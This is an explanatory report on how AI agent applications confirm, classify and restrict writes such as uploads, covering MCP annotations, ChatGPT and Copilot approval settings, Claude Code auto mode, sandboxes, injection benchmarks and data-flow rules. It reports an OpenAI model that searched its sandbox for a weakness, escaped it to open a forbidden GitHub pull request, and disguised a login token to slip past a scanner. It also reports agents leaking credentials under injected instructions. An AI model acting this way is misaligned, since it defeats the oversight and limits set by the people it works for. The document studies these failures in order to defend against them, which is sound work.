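Separate credentials limit what an agent can reach, but a valid credential doesn't show that the user wanted a particular upload, email or edit. The usual way to find out is to ask the user to confirm the action first. This can stop a harmful write that has passed every other check, if the user can see what the agent is about to do.

### A write that nobody asked for

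An agent can make an unwanted write without any attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. But the contest's instructions were to submit results to GitHub as a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code, and the model followed those instead.

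The sandbox should have prevented this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and opened the pull request, whereas earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 made when another company tested the model on the same contest.

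The contest's instructions contained no planted text, so a filter for malicious text would have found nothing. The model had two sets of instructions about where to post and followed the wrong one. An accounting agent could do the same if a client's filing guide gave an address that the firm had told it not to use. A question such as "Publish these results on GitHub, where anyone can read them?" would have let an employee refuse. But an application can only ask about requests that pass through it, and this one left through a hole in the sandbox. Confirmation therefore depends on network limits that stop requests from bypassing the application.

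### From the tool call to the approved action

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is about to upload a file. A complete confirmation step has five stages:

1. **Classify.** The application decides whether the call needs approval.
2. **Hold.** It keeps the call and its arguments away from the receiving service until someone answers.
3. **Show.** It tells the bookkeeper what will go where.
4. **Record.** It stores her answer with her name, the time and the exact call.
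5. **Run.** It carries out the call she approved, with nothing changed.

Ordinary code should control all five stages. If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, a document that misleads it about the upload can also mislead it into not asking. CyberScoop reports that guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need human approval.

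The application needs to withhold a tool call's arguments, as well as the call itself, until the user approves, because the arguments may contain private data. Some tools' developers supply an interface that appears inside the chat. If the application passed the arguments to that interface before asking the user, the developer's code could receive the data even if the user then refused the call. ChatGPT withholds the arguments from the interface until the user has approved the call, according to OpenAI's *Reference*.

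Companies can easily neglect to record exactly what a user approved. The US National Security Agency lists poor approval workflows and limited audit logging among the weaknesses of MCP systems, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. If a log entry reads only "user approved upload", the company can't later tell from it whether the user approved the invoice or the customer list.

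### Classifying calls by method

Most web APIs use HTTP, and every HTTP request has a method. GET normally fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally create, change or remove it. An application can use the method to guess which calls are writes.

OpenAI did so for GPT Actions, which let a custom GPT call an outside API. The developer describes the API's operations in a file and may attach a flag, x-openai-isConsequential, to each one. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives the effect of each setting:

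| Flag | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| True | Asks before every call and offers no "always allow" button |
| False | Offers an "always allow" button |
| Missing | Treats GET as false and every other method as true |

A GET request can still prompt the user for confirmation, but the user can turn off later prompts. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room.

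Microsoft uses the same flag for Copilot's API plugins, which run inside declarative agents (customised versions of Copilot). By default, Copilot shows the user the data and asks for confirmation before sending it to a plugin. It normally offers an "always allow" option for GET requests but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE. Microsoft advises developers to set the flag to true for any action with side effects in another system.

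The developer can override either company's default. Microsoft's example is an operation that creates reminders, where setting the flag to false gives users the "always allow" button. This is reasonable for a reminder, but the same setting would also give users that button for an upload.

Developers can also write the question that Copilot displays. If they don't, Copilot uses their description of the function, and these descriptions are easy to get wrong. Microsoft's own sample describes the operation that creates a reminder as creating a budget.

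### Classifying calls by label

MCP doesn't rely on the HTTP method. A server can attach annotations to each tool, and four of them describe how the tool behaves:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
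| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

A client that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. It might run a tool marked read-only without asking the user, but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but notes that many servers provide no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

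The main difficulty is that the server's developer writes the labels. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files or keeps a copy of everything it receives. When the protocol's designers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

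A client can safely use some labels from an unknown server. If the server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, at worst the user has to answer an unnecessary confirmation prompt. A false read-only label is riskier because the client may let the tool write without asking the user. Most clients trust any server the user has installed, which gives little protection to someone who installs a bad one.

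Even accurate labels can understate the risk of an upload. The protocol's maintainers advise developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* allows a tool limited to a private account to be marked as not open-world, even if another company hosts the account. A tool that uploads files to the bookkeeper's own storage fits both descriptions, so it can have the mildest labels available for a tool that writes. A client that asks for confirmation only before using destructive tools would run it without asking. It is safer to ask before using any tool that a trusted server has not marked as read-only.

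### What replaces GPT Actions

OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and GPT Actions on 11 December 2026. Some workspaces, including those on its FedRAMP service for US government work, have until 11 February 2027. The replacement, plugins, can combine written instructions with apps that connect to outside accounts, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

Custom actions don't transfer automatically, so OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* tells developers to set up and test a replacement before relying on the new plugin. That test should include the confirmation step, because the replacement may not require confirmation even if the developer used the consequential flag to require it in the original action.

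A plugin that needs live data or controlled actions uses an MCP server with annotations. OpenAI checks these annotations when it reviews a plugin and lists wrong or missing ones as a common reason for rejection. It does not verify custom apps that companies add to their own workspaces.

ChatGPT's approval settings no longer depend on the HTTP method. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

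- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads information from an app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it asks only before changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it approves these automatically, and may ask about riskier actions or refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** it runs supported actions without asking. The standard menus for a whole account or workspace leave this out, but an individual app may offer it.

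In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer asked why ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it used an app that could only read. The reply, apparently from someone working on the feature, was that a model decides from the conversation whether to ask, and that read-only tools aren't automatically exempt because they can leak data too. This approach can catch leaks that a rule based on method would miss, but developers can't predict exactly when ChatGPT will ask.

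Administrators should check their settings. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* states that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external writes, but also describes settings that let administrators allow broader use. When an administrator enables both read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT also turns on a setting that enables any actions the app adds later. The app could then gain an upload tool that nobody at the company has reviewed.

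These permissions apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, Workspace Agents have separate controls, and whoever builds an agent decides when it asks for approval. A company that chooses "Always ask" for conversations still has to check when each of its agents asks for approval.

### Writes that look like something else

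A GET request can carry data out in its address, as the image request did in the Superhuman attack. Its method, and probably its label, make it look like a read. To catch it, the application has to check the address or limit which addresses the agent may load. Some APIs use POST for long searches, so the rule also makes the application ask for confirmation of harmless lookups.

Shell commands are harder to classify because an agent may run all of them through a single tool, which can list a folder or upload everything in it. If the application asks about every command, the user gets the same question for both actions. If it doesn't ask, an upload inside a script never appears as a write. The upload from Cowork went through without any approval. Searching commands for the names of familiar upload programs won't reliably catch uploads, since a script can send the same request in many other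 ways.

Classifying the request as it leaves the agent's environment is more reliable. A proxy there can hold an upload no matter which program produced it, but it must be able to read encrypted traffic. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork inspects requests there and rejects those with unfamiliar keys without asking anyone. Automatic rejection is better than asking when the user has no legitimate reason to approve the request.

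The risk of a call also depends on what the agent has already done. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a server that read the calendar and a tool that ran code. No single label describes that combination. One proposed rule requires approval for anything that could send data out once the agent has read text from an untrusted source. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers had five proposals open for new annotations or related features, some of which would give clients the information to apply such a rule. The rule would suit an agent that rarely reads outside documents, but the bookkeeper's agent opens suppliers' PDFs all day, so she would be asked to approve almost every upload.

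### Two messages for the same upload

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to file the March invoice. Hidden instructions in the PDF lead it to prepare an upload of the firm's customer list to a stranger's account at the storage service her firm uses. The application might show her this:

> **Run this command?**
> python3 upload.py
> Connects to: storage.example
> Deny / Allow

All of this is accurate. She is expecting an upload to that service, so she has no reason to deny it. With a few more facts, the application could show her this instead:

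> **Upload customers.xlsx?**
> File: 4.2 MB, from your Clients folder
> To: the account "NT Holdings" at storage.example. This is not your firm's account.
> Who can read it there: members of NT Holdings. Nobody at your firm is a member.
> Don't upload / Upload once

Now she can see that this is the wrong file and the wrong account, without understanding the command. The application has to get these facts from outside the model:

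| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| File name, folder and size | The file itself, read when the application asks |
| Destination | The network request that is waiting to leave |
| Receiving account | The storage service, queried with the credential that the upload will use |
| Who can read the file | The service's membership and sharing settings |
| The user's own account | Her login |

If the model writes the confirmation message, malicious text it has read might lead it to describe an upload as "filing the March invoice". Even without such text, the model may not know which account will receive the file. ChatGPT, for example, keeps apps' credentials out of the model's input, so other software has to identify the account.

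OpenAI lets developers supply that information by adding a profile tool to an MCP server. The tool identifies the connected account from the credentials in the request. OpenAI says the tool is meant to help people with several accounts tell them apart, and an approval message could use the same details. Those details are only as reliable as the server that provides them, since a malicious server could falsely return the name of the bookkeeper's firm.

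An application may be unable to identify the account behind a key that came from a document. Refusing any key that the user or an administrator hasn't registered is safer than showing "unknown account" in the confirmation message, because a person in a hurry might approve the write anyway.

File names can be misleading too. In Rehberger's demonstration, Claude first saved an old conversation as a new file, and the victim would have learned almost nothing from a message offering to upload "notes.txt, 12 KB". The application could add that the agent created the file a minute ago and show the first few lines.

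The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, partly to prevent data leaks. For an upload, those inputs may be only a file ID and a folder ID. A client that displayed those IDs would follow the recommendation, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't know which file was being uploaded or where it was going.

### Running exactly what the person approved

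After the bookkeeper approves an upload, the agent might edit the file before uploading it, or the model might rewrite the call with a different folder. The application has to make sure her approval doesn't carry over to the changed file or call.

The application can check that nothing has changed since the user approved the call by hashing everything that matters, including the tool's name, the arguments, the file's contents and the receiving account. It stores the hash with the user's answer and calculates it again just before the upload. If the two hashes differ, it cancels the call and asks again. When it asks for confirmation, the application can also copy the file to a place the agent can't reach, then upload that copy.

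This works well for a tool that uploads one named file, but less well for a command that runs a script. A hash can cover the script's text, but the script may select its files or download further instructions only after it starts. The bookkeeper would then have approved the script without knowing exactly what it would do. This is a good reason to give an agent a dedicated upload tool and block uploads from the shell.

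Under the current MCP specification, a server can respond to a call by asking for more information, and the client then sends the call again with the user's answers attached. The second request must have a new ID, so an approval tied to the old ID would fail even if nothing important had changed. An approval tied only to the original arguments would still pass, but it wouldn't cover the added answers, one of which might name a different folder. The application should include the answers in a new hash and ask the user again if they affect what it sends or where.

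Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise an agent that repeats a step after an error could pay the same invoice twice with one approval. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that requires a new approval for each call that can write. With this setting, the user can't approve a tool for the rest of the session or permanently.

### The cost of "always allow"

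When a user presses "always allow", the approval covers every later use of that operation, including with files and accounts the user hasn't seen. The bookkeeper might reasonably press it on Monday, when her agent uploads an invoice to the right account. On Thursday, a supplier's PDF contains an instruction to upload the customer list, and the application doesn't ask her before the agent does so because she has already approved uploads.

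In ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to members of managed workspaces, or to anyone for actions that need additional safety review. Some prompts instead offer "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and future low-risk ones through the same connected account. This permission is narrower, but the user has to accept how ChatGPT classifies risk.

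Someone who has to answer the same question forty times a day may soon stop reading it. A standing approval avoids this, and it can cover only some of a tool's uses. The bookkeeper could allow uploads of PDFs from her Invoices folder to her firm's own account for a month. Routine filing would then run without interruption, but uploading the customer list would still need her confirmation because it comes from a different folder. The application would have to check the actual file and account, because the agent could otherwise get the list past the rule by copying it into the Invoices folder under another name.

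### Previews, drafts and undo

A preview shows the result of an action before it takes effect. If the bookkeeper asks her agent to clear out old files, the application can list every file it is about to delete. A draft goes further because the agent only prepares an email, and she can check the message and its recipients before sending it herself. The agent therefore doesn't need permission to send anything. Separate read and write credentials can enforce this if one of them allows drafting without sending.

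The draft has to stay private until she acts. If the agent saves it in a folder that a client can open, the client can already read it. The attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also showed that a message to the user can leak data when the user opens it.

An agent can make some writes without asking for confirmation because the user can undo them. For example, it can move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or save a new version of a spreadsheet and keep the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Reversible edits can serve both aims, because they limit the damage from a mistake and let the agent ask fewer questions.

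Nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. OpenAI closed the pull request on GitHub quickly, but other people still used its contents. An upload to someone else's account therefore counts as irreversible, even if the service has a delete button.

### Which actions should need approval

OpenAI's current guidance for ChatGPT gives examples of actions that may need additional review:

- contacting people, whether by email, chat, comment or invitation
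- adding, changing or removing files and records
- altering an account's settings, including who has access and what is shared
- spending or moving money
- passing on sensitive details about a person, such as their health, finances or identity

An upload falls under two items on this list because it creates a file and often shares sensitive information. Microsoft's advice would also cover uploads, since it applies to any side effect in another system. The Australian guidance calls for human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s general principles from November 2025 were the strictest, requiring applications to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. MCP's July 2026 page on tools recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also calls for prompts on "sensitive operations" but does not list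 them.

Asking for consent before every call would be impractical for an agent that makes hundreds in one task. Even OpenAI's shorter list covers much of an office agent's daily work, because most of it involves creating or editing records. An accounting firm could reasonably let its agent make reversible edits inside a client's workspace without asking, and require confirmation only for payments, permanent deletions, changes to sharing settings and anything that lets a new person or account read a client's data.

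Even a careful list has a weakness, because each approval covers only one action. OpenAI describes another case in which the same long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token, the model disguised the token to get it through. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

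The same could happen with the bookkeeper's files. She might let her agent copy some customer records into a new spreadsheet, save it in a project folder, and a day later share that folder with a supplier. Each request is reasonable by itself. To give her a fair chance of noticing that the supplier would receive customer records, the application would have to track where the records came from and mention them when it asks about sharing the folder.

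## How well human approval and automatic checks work

A confirmation step can show the right file and account and still fail if the person approves without reading. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure measures how often users approve requests they should refuse. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99% of them. Anthropic doesn't report what share of prompts deserved refusal, so the figures don't show whether users are careless or their agents rarely ask for anything harmful. The company suspects that users approve prompts by reflex, partly because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The comparison is some evidence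 for this, but a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command that lists a folder. To measure attention, researchers have to know in advance which requests are harmful.

### What people catch in experiments

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

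The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human review, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to a developer protecting her own company's data. The decline is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. Some of the 7 were mild, and 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 also let it read private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes,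 so participants had little time to tire.

Before the simulated day began, Yan asked another group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" as standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than the sample size suggests. The result still gives companies reason to set some limits themselves, because many users who could write a firm rule will postpone the decision.

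What a prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using one of four interfaces:

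| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

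Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether arranging it better also helped, because the estimated difference between the last two interfaces is compatible with no effect. Better prompts also take longer to review. At forty prompts a day, the bookkeeper would spend about 22 minutes on the best version and 11 on the shortest. Even with the best interface, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave them more reason for suspicion than ordinary office work would.

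An agent can also deceive its user without asking for approval. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, including a mail assistant that leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything questionable, including those who answered "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would need software that can detect such output.

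### Fatigue and the shortcuts people take

More frequent approval requests can make human review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Each request uses up the reviewer's attention and makes the next approval more automatic, so the second system may be less safe than it looks. Attackers can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

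Many people turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a common language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. The study included only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often review works.

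*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A long record of approvals is therefore a poor guide to what a user wants. A product that learned its permissions from past clicks could automatically allow actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

Experienced users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. They also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns versus 5%. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This suits code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but it works poorly for uploads, which may finish before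 anyone has read the command.

### When the person approving also typed the request

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs after an employee pasted in instructions for what they believed was a routine task. If Claude had asked for confirmation, the same employee would have been approving those instructions. They would have had a reason to refuse only if the confirmation request had shown them something new, such as the credentials file or the unfamiliar address.

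Software that compares an agent's actions with the user's wishes has the same weakness, because it treats an attack in the user's message as part of those wishes. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode, Claude Code's automatic replacement for permission prompts. When the researchers put an instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

Anthropic's engineers concluded that the theft could have been stopped only by limiting the agent's environment, either by keeping the credentials folder out of reach or by blocking the outgoing request. In August 2026 the company announced that auto mode should never approve sending secrets outside, and that users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In the announcement, the company did not report rerunning the phishing exercise.

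### Sandboxing removes most of the questions

A sandbox fixes in advance what an agent can reach, so the application can ask for approval less often. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only in the working folder and contact only approved servers. The operating system applies these limits to every script a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

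A developer who used to answer 100 prompts would now answer 16, mostly about something outside the sandbox, where a decision is more likely to matter. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. The sandbox needs to limit both network access and file changes, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one that can change any file may be able to break out of the sandbox.

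Sandboxing can also remove the one approval prompt that would have helped prevent a leak. If a command uploads a file to an approved server, the sandbox allows it to run without asking the user.

### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode hands most of the remaining decisions to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

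1. Reading files and editing those in the project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can talk it into a bad decision.
3. A quick first pass flags anything that might be dangerous.
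4. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged calls and releases most of the harmless ones.
5. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of benign actions. It missed 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. For 1,000 benign actions and 10 overeager ones, these rates give the following results:

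| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 85 | 4 |
| Overeager actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Overeager actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

About two in three blocks are correct with both passes, compared with only about one in ten with the first pass alone. Users would soon learn to ignore a check that was wrong that often. Adding the second pass lets through one more overeager action but prevents 81 false alarms.

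The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, missing 5.7%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

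*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested whether auto mode blocks actions the user hasn't authorised, using deliberately ambiguous tasks. It failed to block 115 of 142 such actions, or 81.0%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, but even among actions of the kind it is supposed to check, the miss rate was 70.3%. The researchers had placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. Offices do produce ambiguous requests, though, such as "send the accounts to the auditor" when the firm has two auditors.

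Anthropic's August figures are more favourable. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the study of professional testers. People refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the number blocked to 943. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples and recommended improvements. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

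Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones.

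### How well models resist injected instructions

The classifier and the reviewer have less to catch if the model ignores hostile text in the first place. Models have improved quickly at this:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeed on one attempt | Attacks that succeed within repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
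| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 figures date from July 2026. Schneier (2026) compares the two models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

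Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 were tested on different benchmarks, so Opus 5's 0.2% doesn't mean it is weaker. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming after Claude models had come close to the best possible score on it.

Repeated attempts matter more to the bookkeeper's firm because a supplier can send as many PDFs as it likes. If Opus 5's rate held outside the test, an attacker who tried 15 times at each of 1,000 firms could expect about 20 successes.

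The choice of test can change which model looks safest. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 3.77% of the instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, and its sister model Luna followed 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did much worse than Sol, and attacks on Luna succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts.

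Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three current Claude models it tested in auto mode. With auto mode and all permission prompts switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models. OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that feature.

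Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who designed them for the newer models and adjusted them after each failure might do better. Willison (2026) would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but wants more independent confirmation. Schneier accepts that defences against specific attacks are improving quickly, but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

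### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some agents rely partly on the model to request confirmation. Operator, the web-browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early example. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Operator asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

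With this arrangement, the model has to recognise that an action needs approval, and the person then has to give the right answer. In one group in Yan's study, a model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all 7 overreaching actions and let 8 of the 11 required ones run without asking. The participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions they saw. A model that asks whenever it should can therefore reduce the number of approval requests without improving people's answers.

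Besides asking for approval, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can let the person change an action's details before it runs. The bookkeeper could then correct the destination folder without rejecting the whole upload and starting again.

### Rules on where data may go

The software around a model can enforce rules regardless of what the model decides. In one approach, called information-flow control, the software records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, then blocks any tool call that would send it to anyone else.

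CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts details from untrusted documents but can't call tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, records each value's origin and permitted recipients, and checks that record before every tool call. A malicious PDF can still supply a false invoice total, but it can't add a step to the program.

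Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, which checks each call against rules on data and tools. Omega stores these rules in a protected part of the computer that the agent can't alter, and keeps a log that reveals any later tampering. In the researchers' tests, it blocked a range of attacks through MCP servers.

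Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks data in a similar way. When an agent creates a file, the file inherits the recorded history of everything that went into it, so copying the raw invoice rows into a new report doesn't hide where they came from. The monitor classifies each important action as allowed, a violation or unknown before the agent takes it. The strict version blocks violations and unknowns.

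The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. That is lower than the 24.2% of unsafe requests that people approved with the best interface, although the two tests used different measures.

The auditor's summary totals inherit the history of the raw invoice rows, so a crude rule would block them too. Someone has to specify that adding up the rows makes the result safe to send, and do the same for every other permitted use of the data.

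A fixed rule is also no more reliable than the labels it uses, so letting a model assign them brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules are supposed to remove. Yan tested a model that sorts tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation of rules that should always block a category, it let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

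Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is much simpler to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes text from sources that the user has no reason to trust.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The list resembles Willison's trifecta, but the last item is broader because it also covers damage such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval or some other reliable check. A small firm can apply the rule with pen and paper. The bookkeeper's agent has all three properties, so under the rule the firm must either fall back on human approval or divide the work between sessions.

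### An upload with a stranger's key

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to file the March invoice, and hidden instructions in the PDF lead it to use an attacker's key, so the file goes to her firm's usual storage service but into the wrong account. The answers below follow from how each check works:

| Check | Would it stop the upload? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that shows only the command | Probably not | She expects an upload to this address |
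| Approval that names the receiving account | Perhaps | She has to read the name and notice that it is wrong |
| Sandbox with a list of allowed domains | No | The service is on the list |
| Auto mode | Uncertain | The upload matches her request, and the classifier never receives the PDF that supplied the key |
| The model's own resistance | Usually | The model may ignore the instructions, but some attacks succeed |
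| Data-flow rule that names allowed domains | No | The domain is correct |
| Data-flow rule that names accounts or tracks where the key came from | Yes, if it covers the request | The account is wrong, and the key came from an untrusted document |
| Rule of Two | Not by itself | It limits what the agent can do but doesn't inspect keys |
| Proxy that accepts only the session's own credential | Yes | The attacker's key doesn't match |

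Auto mode would have had a better chance against the original attack on Claude Cowork, because its default rules block sending data to a service the user never specified, and the user in that attack had asked for an analysis, not an upload. Anthropic's engineers, however, write that the attack contained nothing unusual for model-based defences to catch.

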